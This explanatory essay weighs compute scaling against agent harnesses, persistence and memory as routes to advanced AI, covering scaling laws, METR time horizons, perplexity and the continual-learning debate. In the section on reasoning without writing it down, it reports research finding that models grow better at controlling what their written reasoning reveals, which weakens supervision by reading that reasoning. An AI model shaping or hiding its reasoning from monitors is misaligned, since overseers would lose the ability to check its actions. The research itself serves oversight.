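# Scaling compute versus adding agency, persistence and memory: which leads to advanced AI, and what each means for risk

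## What a static model lacks and what an agent adds

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text that plausibly follows it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Over the past decade developers improved AI mostly by training larger models with more computing power, or "compute". Some of them now expect that more compute will produce systems that match people across most work. Others think that a model which answers a question and then stops lacks people's ability to work on something for weeks, keep track of what they have done and get better at it. Adding those abilities might also add dangers that a question-answering program does not have.

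### How developers make a model

A model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units with connections between them. Each connection has a numerical strength, called its weight. Training adjusts the weights, and training compute is the amount of calculation this takes.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how models are trained in stages. In pretraining, developers run billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the network, and an algorithm changes the weights whenever the network gets something wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the result. Much of it is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. In mathematics and programming,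 a computer can check the answers.

Once a company releases a leading model, its weights are frozen, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer. A user who praises a chatbot for a good answer does not change its weights.

### A function of its input

Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, describe a model as a memory-less function:

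f(p) → a

Here p is the prompt, meaning all the input text, and a is the answer. Developers usually add some randomness, so the same prompt can give different answers. The function f does not change between calls, so it retains nothing from the previous p or a.

Chatbots can refer back to earlier messages because the surrounding software sends those messages to the model again with each request. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, documentation for programmers who build on the company's Claude models, gives an example in which the first request contains only a greeting and comes to 12 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The second comes to 30 because it includes the greeting and the model's reply as well as a follow-up question. The programmer can even invent the model's earlier replies, and the model will continue from them. Anthropic is testing an option that stores the conversation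 on its own servers for a short time, so the programmer doesn't have to resend it.

The context window limits all this. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* defines it as the maximum number of tokens, input and output together, that a model can use in one call. Several models now have windows of one to two million tokens, and two million is roughly 25 novels. Long windows take a lot of compute to run because, as van Duijn and colleagues note, compute in the standard design grows with the square of the length.

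A model can do something that looks very much like learning within its context window, which is called in-context learning. A model shown a dozen invoices labelled under a company's private coding scheme will often label the next one correctly. Its weights don't change, so it loses this skill if the next call doesn't include the examples.

A model whose weights do not change after training, and which starts each session with no record of earlier ones, is a static model.

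### One bug, two days

Suppose an online shop charges the wrong tax on some orders, and on Monday a programmer asks a static model for help. She pastes in a customer's complaint and the file that calculates tax, and the model suggests a change. She makes the change and runs the shop's automatic tests, but two fail. She pastes in the failures, and the model suggests that the code converts time zones incorrectly, so orders placed near midnight get the next day's rate. On Tuesday she opens a new session, and the model's input contains nothing from Monday. She can explain it all again or find the old conversation. The model's individual replies may have been excellent, but she had to carry all the information from one step to the next.

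Now put the same model, with the same weights, inside a harness. A harness is the software around a model that decides which tools it can use, what it sees and what it remembers. This one has tools for reading files, editing them and running tests, and it has a file for notes. It runs a loop:

1. The harness assembles an input from the task, a list of the tools and everything that has happened so far in the session.
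2. The model produces an output, which may include a request to use a tool, such as running the tests.
3. The harness carries out the request. The model itself only ever writes text.
4. The harness adds the result to the history and calls the model again.
5. When the model produces an output with no tool request in it, the loop ends.

A model running in such a loop is an agent. Anthropic estimates in the documentation for its agent software that a quick question takes two or three passes through the loop, while a complicated change to a program can take dozens of tool calls in a row.

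On Monday the agent reads the tax file, edits it, gets the two failures back and traces them to the time zones. Before the session ends, it writes three lines in the notes file: the cause, what it has fixed, and a warning that the refund code uses the same conversion and still needs checking. On Tuesday the context window is empty again, but the agent reads the notes first and goes straight to the refund code.

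Real products work much like this. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, another page of developer documentation, recommends that the first session on a software project create a progress log and a checklist, and that every later session read them at the start and update them at the end. When a developer switches the tool on, Anthropic's system adds an instruction warning the model that its context window "might be reset at any moment". The page also advises marking a feature as complete only after testing it from end to end, which is sensible because a later session has little reason to doubt a false note from an earlier one.

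The model itself did not change overnight. On Tuesday, the agent differed from the static model only in having three lines of text and a program that fed them to the model.

### Three places to keep a record

The notes file is one of three different things that people call memory. *AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey that compares AI systems with the brain, sorts them by where the information is kept: in the context window, in storage outside the model, or in the weights.

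**Text in the context window** lasts only as long as the harness keeps it there, and harnesses vary in what they keep. Current models write private reasoning before they act. Some harnesses discard this reasoning after each action, so the model has to work out the situation again from a bare list of its past moves. A setting called retained reasoning keeps it in the window. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that setting and compaction, which makes room in a filling window by replacing the long history with a summary rather than simply deleting the oldest messages. A summary can still omit a detail that later matters. Anthropic's engineering post *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a system that avoids this problem by storing the full session log outside the window, where the harness can look things up.

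**Notes outside the model** can last indefinitely. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, each session begins with a fresh context window, and the harness loads up to the first 200 lines of notes that the model wrote in earlier sessions, as Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* sets out. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) has a formula for arrangements of this kind. Slightly simplified, it is

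y = f<sub>θ</sub>(x + retrieved part of M)

where x is the current input, M is the store of notes and θ stands for the weights. M changes from step to step and θ does not. So a note can influence the model only when the harness retrieves it and puts it into the prompt, and even then it is one more piece of text for the model to weigh.

A longer context window gives the model more room to work in, but it does not replace memory. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) points out that it provides no storage between sessions and no way to pick out the relevant item from months of history. Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) add in their survey of memory methods, *Learning to Remember*, that a real memory requires deciding what to store, when to update it, and what to do when two entries conflict.

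**Changes to the weights** are the closest equivalent to human learning. Developers make them between releases, but updating a model continuously from each day's experience is much harder, partly because new training tends to damage old abilities (catastrophic forgetting). Continuous updates would also make a system harder to supervise. Anyone with access to a notes file can read it and delete a line, but Han and colleagues rate memory inside the model as the hardest kind to audit and delete.

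Whether notes count as learning depends partly on how "learning" is defined. Transformer says they don't, and compares a model with stored chat notes to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. Han and colleagues ask whether the stored material improves later behaviour or the system merely recalls it, which is a more useful question because an experiment can answer it.

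### Agency, persistence and memory come apart

Discussions of agents often fail to distinguish agency, persistence and memory, probably because commercial products tend to include all three. Agency is the degree to which a system pursues goals by choosing its own actions over many steps. Persistence means keeping state, such as notes, goals or learned skills, from one session or task to the next. Memory, in the loosest sense, is any record the system can use.

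A program that plays draughts from the current position alone has some agency, since it pursues a win over dozens of moves, but it needs no memory of the game and carries nothing into the next one. A chatbot answering questions about a long novel in its context window has memory but very little agency, and it loses the novel when the session ends. Persistence without memory of events is unusual, but it exists. For example, a harness could run a model every night with the same instruction to label new customer complaints and keep no record of earlier runs, so that only the goal persists.

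There is no settled definition of an AI agent. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of such systems, acknowledges this and uses a cluster of properties instead: the system can reach a goal without exact instructions, acts on the world with little human mediation, and behaves as if pursuing an objective. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) breaks agency into autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Neither list includes memory. This matters for risk because a finding about agents that act for hours on end may not apply to a chatbot that remembers a user's birthday.

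### Two meanings of "scaling alone"

Scaling alone, in the strict sense, means improving a model only by training it with more compute and data, then using it as a static model. In the broad sense, it means spending more compute of any kind, including on reinforcement learning and longer reasoning before each answer, without a new method of learning.

The strict claim that larger pretraining runs alone are enough already looks dated. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone. But reinforcement learning and longer reasoning are also ways of using more compute, so people who hold the broader view that scaling compute is enough can count the same history as a success.

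Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI quoted in Transformer, takes roughly the broad view. He thinks lasting learning after release is a tempting distraction for researchers, and that "all we need to do is keep scaling systems" to get something indistinguishable from human learning. "Systems" here could include a harness and a notes file. Other researchers expect that AI will need major changes to its algorithms, or entirely new types of model, before it can learn as people do.

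The tax bug shows how easily the two camps can argue while agreeing about everything that happened on Monday and Tuesday. A critic of strict scaling can say that compute was not enough, because the model needed a harness and a notes file to finish the job. A defender of broad scaling can reply that the model used an ordinary text file, that this involved no new method of learning, and that more compute made the model good enough to use the file well. The narrower question on which they could really disagree is whether fixed weights plus text the model writes for itself can replace what people gain by learning on the job, or whether the weights have to keep changing after release.

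### What would count as advanced AI

The answer also depends on how advanced AI is defined. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the organisation behind a well-known series of puzzle tests, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". OpenAI's Charter, the company's statement of principles, defines it in terms of work, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

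A model that left training with nearly every useful skill might satisfy a work-based definition but fail ARC Prize's if it were slow to learn a skill invented the following year. OpenAI's wording favors agents. It requires autonomy, so a model that only answers questions cannot qualify, however good its answers are. Some definitions also include memory. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) compares AI with a well-educated adult and includes long-term memory storage among the abilities it scores. GPT-5, a 2025 model, got 57% overall and zero for long-term memory storage. The score is too old to be good evidence about present systems, but a strictly static model fails a definition like this however well it reasons.

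The evidence has limits too. Fitted trends show how quickly performance has risen, but they can't guarantee that it will keep rising. Theoretical arguments can identify something a fixed model lacks, but that doesn't show that any job requires it. Running one model with and without memory isolates what memory adds, but only on the tasks tested, and tests of repeated practice have the same limit. Results from real work are closer to what people care about, but they don't separate the model's contribution from those of the harness and the human helpers. Forecasts record only informed opinion. Staged tests show what dangerous behavior agents are capable of under chosen conditions, and incidents show what some agents have done outside them, but neither shows how often to expect such behavior.

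## What the scaling trends show

The best-known argument for relying on compute is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. It draws on the history of AI research in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where researchers repeatedly tried to build human expertise into their programs. This helped at first, but general methods that could use more computing power, mainly search and learning, eventually worked better. Sutton called the lesson bitter because researchers had found building in expertise more satisfying.

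Supporters of large language models often cite the essay, but it recommends any method that keeps improving as compute grows, which might include an agent that learns from its own experience. A case for scaling language models in particular therefore requires measurements of those models.

### Scaling laws

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) measured how a language model's loss changes with scale. In pretraining, a model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss on a token is −ln q, where q is the probability it gave to the token that came next, so the loss is close to zero for a confident correct prediction and large for a confident wrong one. Averaged over a large body of text, loss fell smoothly as the researchers increased the compute, the size of the model or the amount of training text. For each of the three, every tenfold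 increase cut the loss by roughly the same percentage, and some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted a formula to the results:

L = E + A/N<sup>a</sup> + B/D<sup>b</sup>

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because text is not perfectly predictable. The other two terms are the loss added by having a finite model and finite data. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so a developer with a fixed compute budget can train a larger model only on less data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that N and D should grow in about equal proportion, which meant that other laboratories had been building models too big for their data.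 Their model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat a model four times its size that had used about the same compute.

The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. For Chinchilla, they give a predicted loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. The table repeats the calculation for larger compute budgets, splitting the extra compute equally between model and data.

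| Compute | Parameters | Tokens | Model penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 10 times | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.056 | 0.118 | 1.86 |
| 100 times | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |

Increasing compute tenfold lowers the loss by about 0.07, and the next tenfold increase lowers it by 0.05. Researchers often convert the loss, L, to perplexity, which is e<sup>L</sup>. A perplexity of 6.9 means the model is as uncertain on average as if it were choosing between 6.9 equally likely tokens. The first tenfold increase lowers perplexity from 6.9 to about 6.5.

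The smooth curve has held up much better than the original constants, which failed to replicate. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt*, recovered the data from the original paper's charts, refitted the formula and got a floor E of about 1.82. That is slightly above the loss the original constants predict for 100 times Chinchilla's compute.

A bigger problem is that loss is an average over every token, and most tokens are easy to predict, such as commas and word endings. Suppose one token in 100,000 is the answer to a certain kind of algebra problem, and a larger model raises the probability of getting that token right from 1% to 90%. The model now solves most of these problems instead of almost none, but its average loss has fallen by only 0.000045. So the formula can predict an unbuilt model's loss, but not what that model will be able to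 do.

### Small errors over long tasks

There is a neat argument that small improvements matter more than they seem to. Suppose a task takes many steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the whole thing. The chance of finishing H steps is p<sup>H</sup>. Setting that to one half gives the number of steps the model can complete half the time:

H = ln 0.5 / ln p

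At 99% accuracy per step, H, the number of steps a model has a 50% chance of completing without an error, is about 69. At 99.9%, it is about 693. A test of single steps would show an improvement of less than one percentage point, which looks like a technology nearing its limits, even though the model could handle tasks ten times as long.

The argument assumes that errors are independent and that the model can't repair them. Sinha, Arun and colleagues tested the first assumption in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). To measure execution alone, they gave models the plan and the necessary facts, in the form of a dictionary that paired words with numbers. At each turn the model had to look up some words and add their numbers to a running total. Larger models did this correctly for far more turns, even where a small model was almost perfect on a single turn, which supports the argument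 for scale.

But accuracy per step also fell as the task went on, partly because earlier mistakes in the model's own record led to more. When the researchers planted mistakes in the history, models made more mistakes afterwards. Making the models larger did not fix this, but models that used extra compute to reason before each answer were largely immune.

But errors in real work are often repairable, so an agent that catches most of its mistakes could complete much longer tasks than its accuracy per step would suggest. The agent with the tax bug, for example, corrected its own edit after two tests failed.

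### How fast scores are rising

Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*). The research group Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It has used the index to compare reasoning models with non-reasoning models. Reasoning models write out private working before they answer, and developers train them to do this largely through reinforcement learning. Epoch AI fitted one straight line to ten non-reasoning models that set records between March 2023 and February 2025, and another to 13 record-setting reasoning models released from September 2024 to June 2026. The lines rise by 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models.

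The speed-up fits scaling in the broad sense better than in the strict one. GPT-4 scored 126 in 2023 and Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026, but nobody knows how much extra useful work those 36 points represent. A straight line on this scale could mean that usefulness is growing slowly or explosively.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a unit that is easier to interpret. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled human time, that a system completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks and times them. It then runs an agent on each task six times and fits a curve to the results, which in its simplest form is

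P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>β</sup>)

where t is the human time for a task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon. At t = h the probability is one half. A horizon of two hours doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours. Agents usually finish much faster than people do.

METR first estimated that time horizons doubled about every seven months. Its January 2026 update put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used new and harder tasks and estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth in a year. The best public models now have time horizons of 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, up from about one hour in March 2025.

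These figures are imprecise. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. METR's March 2026 note on modelling choices estimates that noise in the human times might inflate the best models' horizons enough to justify cutting them by 30%, and it doesn't rule out 60%. Still, at the current rate of doubling, even a 60% cut would set the trend back by less than five months. The imprecision is therefore a serious problem when comparing two models, but it has little effect on judging whether progress is fast.

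METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of a little over two hours succeeded every time on about a third of tasks and failed every time on another third. If random, independent slips explained the failures, the agent would have had close to a 50% chance of success on nearly every one of those tasks. Apparently, GPT-5 could do some things and not others, and the longer tasks contained more of the things it couldn't do. So the compounding formula, at least in its simple form, is probably not the main reason horizons have grown.

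The tasks are also cleaner than most jobs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November tests included some work that requires judgment, such as designing new evaluations for AI, and that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolating these horizons badly overstates what agents do in practice. He has a point about current horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents complete 46% of the research tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours, which suggests a horizon nearer to three hours than 27. But the completion rate was 23% in March, so performance on real work is also improving rapidly.

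### Reasoning without writing it down

An agent in METR's tests can write out its reasoning, run code and react to the result, and some of its success must come from these abilities. Removing them all is one way to find out what the network can do unaided. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes an attempt to do this (CoT stands for chain of thought, or written reasoning). The testers told GPT-6 Astra to give its final answer as the first token of its reply, on 31 sets of short-answer questions and six other sets that needed slightly longer responses.

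The testers' best guess is a horizon of 15 to 40 minutes. The same method gave about three minutes for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. Based on earlier data, they had expected horizons to reach 30 minutes only at the end of the decade.

The estimate depends on the odd assumption that Astra would score zero on ten imaginary sets of questions, with problems that would take people between two and 96 hours. The testers added these sets because Astra scored 98% or more on ten of the real ones, which left the fitted curve poorly constrained. The real short-answer data alone gave a horizon of 2.5 hours with no meaningful upper limit. Adding the ten imaginary sets reduced this to 19 minutes, while adding only three gives about 40 minutes. One reader objected that this overrides the model the testers claimed to be fitting, which is true, although a curve fitted to nearly perfect scores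 is not very reliable either. The UK AI Security Institute got a similar figure, 30 minutes, using only mathematics. Astra's results also varied a lot between tasks. It solved all of the lookup problems that chained up to ten facts together, but only 31% of the sudokus.

The roughly fiftyfold gap between METR's 27 hours and the other suite's half hour does not show how much written reasoning and tools extend what a model can do. METR's tasks involve editing files and debugging programs over many steps, while the other suite consists mostly of questions with a one-token answer. The human times come from different people doing different things, and the 27 hours is a maximum across public models. Measuring the effect of written reasoning and tools would require testing models on the same tasks with and without them.

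A side experiment is more directly relevant to compute. The testers added a meaningless count from 1 to 500 to the end of competition mathematics questions, and Astra's score rose from 77% to about 89%. The count gives the network more positions at which to calculate before it has to answer. Counts didn't always help, and on one test of strategic choices a short count lowered the score.

The OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) found that models get better at reasoning without writing down the steps as the perplexity of the base model (the model after pretraining and before any further training) goes down. Some changes of architecture also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models instead made models better at controlling what their written reasoning shows. The perplexity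 result is the clearest recent evidence that pretraining still improves reasoning as well as fluency. Better pretraining also makes it harder to supervise agents by reading their reasoning, because they need to write less of it down.

### Everything grew at once

None of these trends comes from an experiment in which only compute changed. As developers bought more chips, they also expanded reinforcement learning, improved their data and wrote better harnesses.

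The usual measure of compute, "effective compute", combines growth in hardware with improvements in algorithms. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that compute per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year and spending on hardware 2.5-fold. Better algorithms also cut the compute needed for a given level of performance to about a third each year, which is equivalent to a threefold gain. Multiplying the three factors gives 11.25, which they round down to tenfold annual growth. The algorithmic gain is the largest factor, so anyone who plots ability against effective compute and credits the result to scaling is attributing to hardware a great deal of progress that came from new ideas.

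Harnesses also affect the figures, but less visibly. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it also updated the harness of Codex, its programming agent. OpenAI reports that the new model and harness together finish tasks on a web-browsing benchmark 1.9 times faster than before. METR chooses a harness to suit each model it tests. That is sensible if the aim is to find out what a model can do at its best, but it means that the horizon trend describes agents and can't be used to separate improvements in models from improvements in harnesses.

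Reinforcement learning may have sped up progress temporarily. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's January figures, predicts that the faster trend will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending. A developer that uses 1% of its compute for reinforcement learning can multiply that amount by 50 while increasing its total compute by only about half. Once reinforcement learning uses half the budget, it can't grow much faster than the budget does. METR's November figure is still about tenfold a year, so either the slowdown hasn't arrived or something else has made up for it.

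AI may be speeding up its own development. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. METR roughly estimated that about 80% of the speed-up came from researchers using AI in their work, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. The findings also concern only the change in speed. Training compute was growing throughout, and the models would presumably have improved a good deal less without that growth.

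### Perplexity as a yardstick

In late 2026 OpenAI proposed prediction loss as an industry-wide measure of capability. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies compare their models by the perplexity of the base model and build shared safety standards on it, and he published OpenAI's own figures as a start. Such a measure would be useful to regulators because it is a single number and, unlike a count of chips or operations, reflects better algorithms as well as larger budgets.

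OpenAI's own figures are some of the best evidence against relying on perplexity. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity, the quantity in the scaling laws, hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Over the same period the Epoch index rose from 126 to 153. If both sets of numbers are right, almost all of this large improvement came from post-training and reasoning. Perplexity then improved sharply between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, in the same year that unwritten reasoning jumped, as one would expect from the findings of Wang and colleagues.

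The perplexity figures may be wrong. Perplexity per token depends on token length, and OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. OpenAI also admits that it had little test text that the models hadn't seen in training. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the flat stretch is a measurement artifact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

Mowshowitz considers perplexity a highly useful measure but sees two weaknesses. It covers only pretraining, so he thinks it misses at least half the picture. Companies also use different tokenizers, data and training methods, which change the score and make it hard to compare models across companies. A limit on perplexity might push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which perplexity doesn't measure. If the period from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 is any guide, a company could comply with such a limit for years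 and still make its models far more capable.

Loss seems to be a good measure of what pretraining contributes, but pretraining is now one of several things that determine what a system can do. A safety standard that measured only pretraining would have a large gap. OpenAI's figures are further evidence against the strict claim for scaling as the route to advanced AI.

### Data, power and money

The trends can continue only while developers can find more text, electricity and money. Epoch AI estimated some time ago that there are about 300 trillion tokens of high-quality text and that developers would run out between 2026 and 2032, according to Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI*. The Chinchilla rule allows a rough check. It scales data and model size equally, so data grows with the square root of compute. Genewein and colleagues put the growth of compute in the largest training runs at about four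 times a year, so data would double each year. Starting from Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens in 2022, annual doubling passes 300 trillion around 2030. Developers who train smaller models, which are cheaper to run, on extra text would reach that limit sooner.

Power is a more local problem. A company can order chips faster than it can connect a gigawatt of electricity to one building. The newest AI sites are on the scale of gigawatts, and one gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

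Money probably sets the firmest limit. If spending on hardware keeps growing by 2.5 times a year, a company that spends $1 billion this year would be spending nearly $100 billion a year in five years. No company can sustain that growth for long. But if spending stopped growing and the other two factors in the DeepMind estimate continued, effective compute would still grow by 4.5 times a year, and a tenfold increase would take about 18 months instead of about 12. The 4.5 figure is probably too high for that case, since finding better algorithms also takes large and expensive experiments.

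Using the models also costs money. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026 at list prices, up 62% from September, and that the heaviest tenth used $23,000 or more. Genewein and colleagues expect the compute cost of a fixed job to fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, the median researcher's October workload would cost $150 a day or less in two years, though researchers will probably run more agents instead of spending less.

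METR saw no sign in Anthropic's data of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, though Infobae reports that METR changed its mind several times and has no confidence in the conclusion. Genewein and colleagues suggest that if text runs short, developers could train on data that models generate by acting in simulations and in the real world. Scaling would then depend on agents for training data.

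## Arguments that a fixed model is missing something

Trends such as METR's measure how well models perform at release, not whether a model would do a job better after six months in it. Several critics of scaling think people have a lasting advantage in improving with experience on the job. Others think the problem starts earlier, in how models learn from their training data or in what that data contains.

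### Learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, made the best-known version of the first argument in June 2025. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce the podcast, for example by tidying transcripts and picking clips to post. These are short tasks with text in and text out, and he rated the models five out of ten at them. He still hired people. The reasoning of Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, runs roughly as follows:

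1. Workers are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and make many small improvements with practice.
2. A user can teach a released model only by giving it text, such as better instructions.
3. Text can't carry most of what practice teaches.
4. So a model may do many parts of a job, but it can't replace the employee.

Patel defends the third premise with an analogy. If a saxophone teacher gave each student one attempt, sent her away at the first mistake, and handed the next student written notes on what went wrong, no student would learn to play.

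The analogy is a little unfair because a beginner lacks the skill itself, while a model that edits transcripts already writes well and mostly lacks knowledge of what Patel likes. Notes convey preferences much better than skills, so a professional saxophonist could read a page about how a band plays a song and then play it adequately.

Patel has a better argument from his own experience. When he wrote essays with a model, its first few paragraphs were bad, but it began to make good suggestions after he showed it his rewrites. It lost everything it had learned from them when the session ended. Claude Code also sometimes undid an optimization he had worked hard on with it, because the session summary left out the reason for the optimization.

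Zvi Mowshowitz thinks a determined user could fix most of this. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, he suggests giving the model a curated set of Patel's past edits at the start of each session, and adding a code comment to explain why an optimization is there. He argues that a hundred hours is not much, since companies spend years training some employees. Users can also easily return a model to exactly the same state and try a different lesson, which no teacher can do with a student. Mowshowitz agrees that nobody has solved continual learning, but he expects that models without it would still transform the economy.

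Nathan Lambert, who takes the broad view of scaling, disputes the goal. In a passage that khushalm20 quotes in *do we need models to be continuous learners?*, Lambert writes that developers are now trying to get from the Wright brothers' aeroplane to the Boeing 737, and are no longer trying to build a bird. Patel's first premise describes how people become useful, and a machine might become useful in a different way.

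Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, agrees with much of Patel's essay but doubts that human learning is fundamentally different from how models learn. A person notices that something went well or badly and adjusts, which is much like reinforcement learning. Models judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each attempt, but Greenblatt considers these differences of degree and thinks both are shrinking. If he is right, better reinforcement learning might close the gap without any new principle. In 2025 he also thought that agents failed at useful work mostly for reasons other than a lack of learning on the job, such as getting confused. Agents now manage much longer tasks, so that lack may account for more of the remaining failures.

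Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered Patel in a February 2026 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei said that programmers who use Claude Code rarely complain that it lacks a year's experience at their company. Patel replied that programming is unusual because the code is a written record of the work. Amodei took this as support for his view that, by reading the code into its context window, the model picks up what a new employee might take six months to learn.

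Patel and Amodei are probably both right about code. They disagree about how much of what other jobs require is written down, or could be. Patel asked about his video editors, who spend months learning his taste and his audience's. Amodei expects a model to study old episodes, edit history and online reactions, and to ask the staff questions. This should work for any preference that Patel can state or that his past choices clearly show. It is less convincing for judgments he can't explain, where he would have to correct the model many times.

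Amodei, whose company Anthropic sells such models, thinks pretraining, reinforcement learning and in-context learning "may just be enough" for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center, and that they will at least get most of the way there. Anthropic is also working on continual learning. Transformer reports that Amodei had already said in August 2025 that there was some evidence this problem was easier than it looks.

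### Training skills in beforehand

*Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* adds a second argument. AI companies pay an industry of suppliers for reinforcement learning environments, which are practice settings where a model learns tasks such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. People don't have to practice in advance on every program they might use. Patel argues that if models will soon learn such things on the job, this training is pointless, and if they won't, AGI is not close.

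This is weak evidence about what the companies believe, because a company that expected to have a true learner in two years would still need something to sell until then. Amodei replies that rather than cover every skill, Anthropic wants enough variety in training for the model to handle tasks it never practised, just as pretraining on varied text lets it write sentences it has never seen.

Patel also considers the reply that it is cheaper to teach a skill once in training than again for every customer. He accepts this for browsers and other common tools, but thinks people underrate how much of a job is specific to one company. He describes a biologist whose work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher at dinner with the biologist called this a textbook problem and said they could easily train a model for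 it. Patel argues that nobody would build a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task. This argument is about cost, so it would be weaker if agents could build the pipelines themselves. Patel has considered a model that sets its own practice problems, and thinks it sounds very hard.

Some of Patel's opponents want to automate AI research first and let the automated researchers discover how to learn from experience. Patel finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could work out an algorithm that people have failed to find for decades. But a system can help build an ability it lacks. METR's finding that AI has sped up Anthropic's research makes this route look more plausible than it did when Patel wrote.

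Patel thinks that if copies of a model could learn in thousands of different jobs and then pool what they had learned, one system might eventually become superintelligent in effect without any better algorithm. He expects this to happen gradually because the first versions will work badly, competitors will imitate them, and the thousandth copy doing consulting work will learn fewer new things than the first.

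### Generalizing from too much data

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks the problem starts in training. In November 2025, he told Patel in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that models generalize dramatically worse than people, meaning they are worse at applying what they have learned to situations unlike those they trained on. In his example, a programmer asks a model that does very well on difficult tests to fix a bug. The model introduces a second bug, and when she points that out, it brings back the first.

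Sutskever compares models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and then generate more. Most people would expect a student who does very well after only 100 hours of practice to have a better career. He also suspects that researchers choose reinforcement learning tasks with the public benchmarks in mind, which would raise scores more than usefulness.

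The rest of his argument can be set out in steps:

1. People learn from a tiny fraction of the data that models need, and what they know, they know more deeply.
2. Evolution might explain this for vision and movement, but it can't have prepared anyone for algebra or programming, which people also learn well.
3. So people probably have a better method of learning, and not only better inherited knowledge.
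4. More of the present kind of training won't supply that method.

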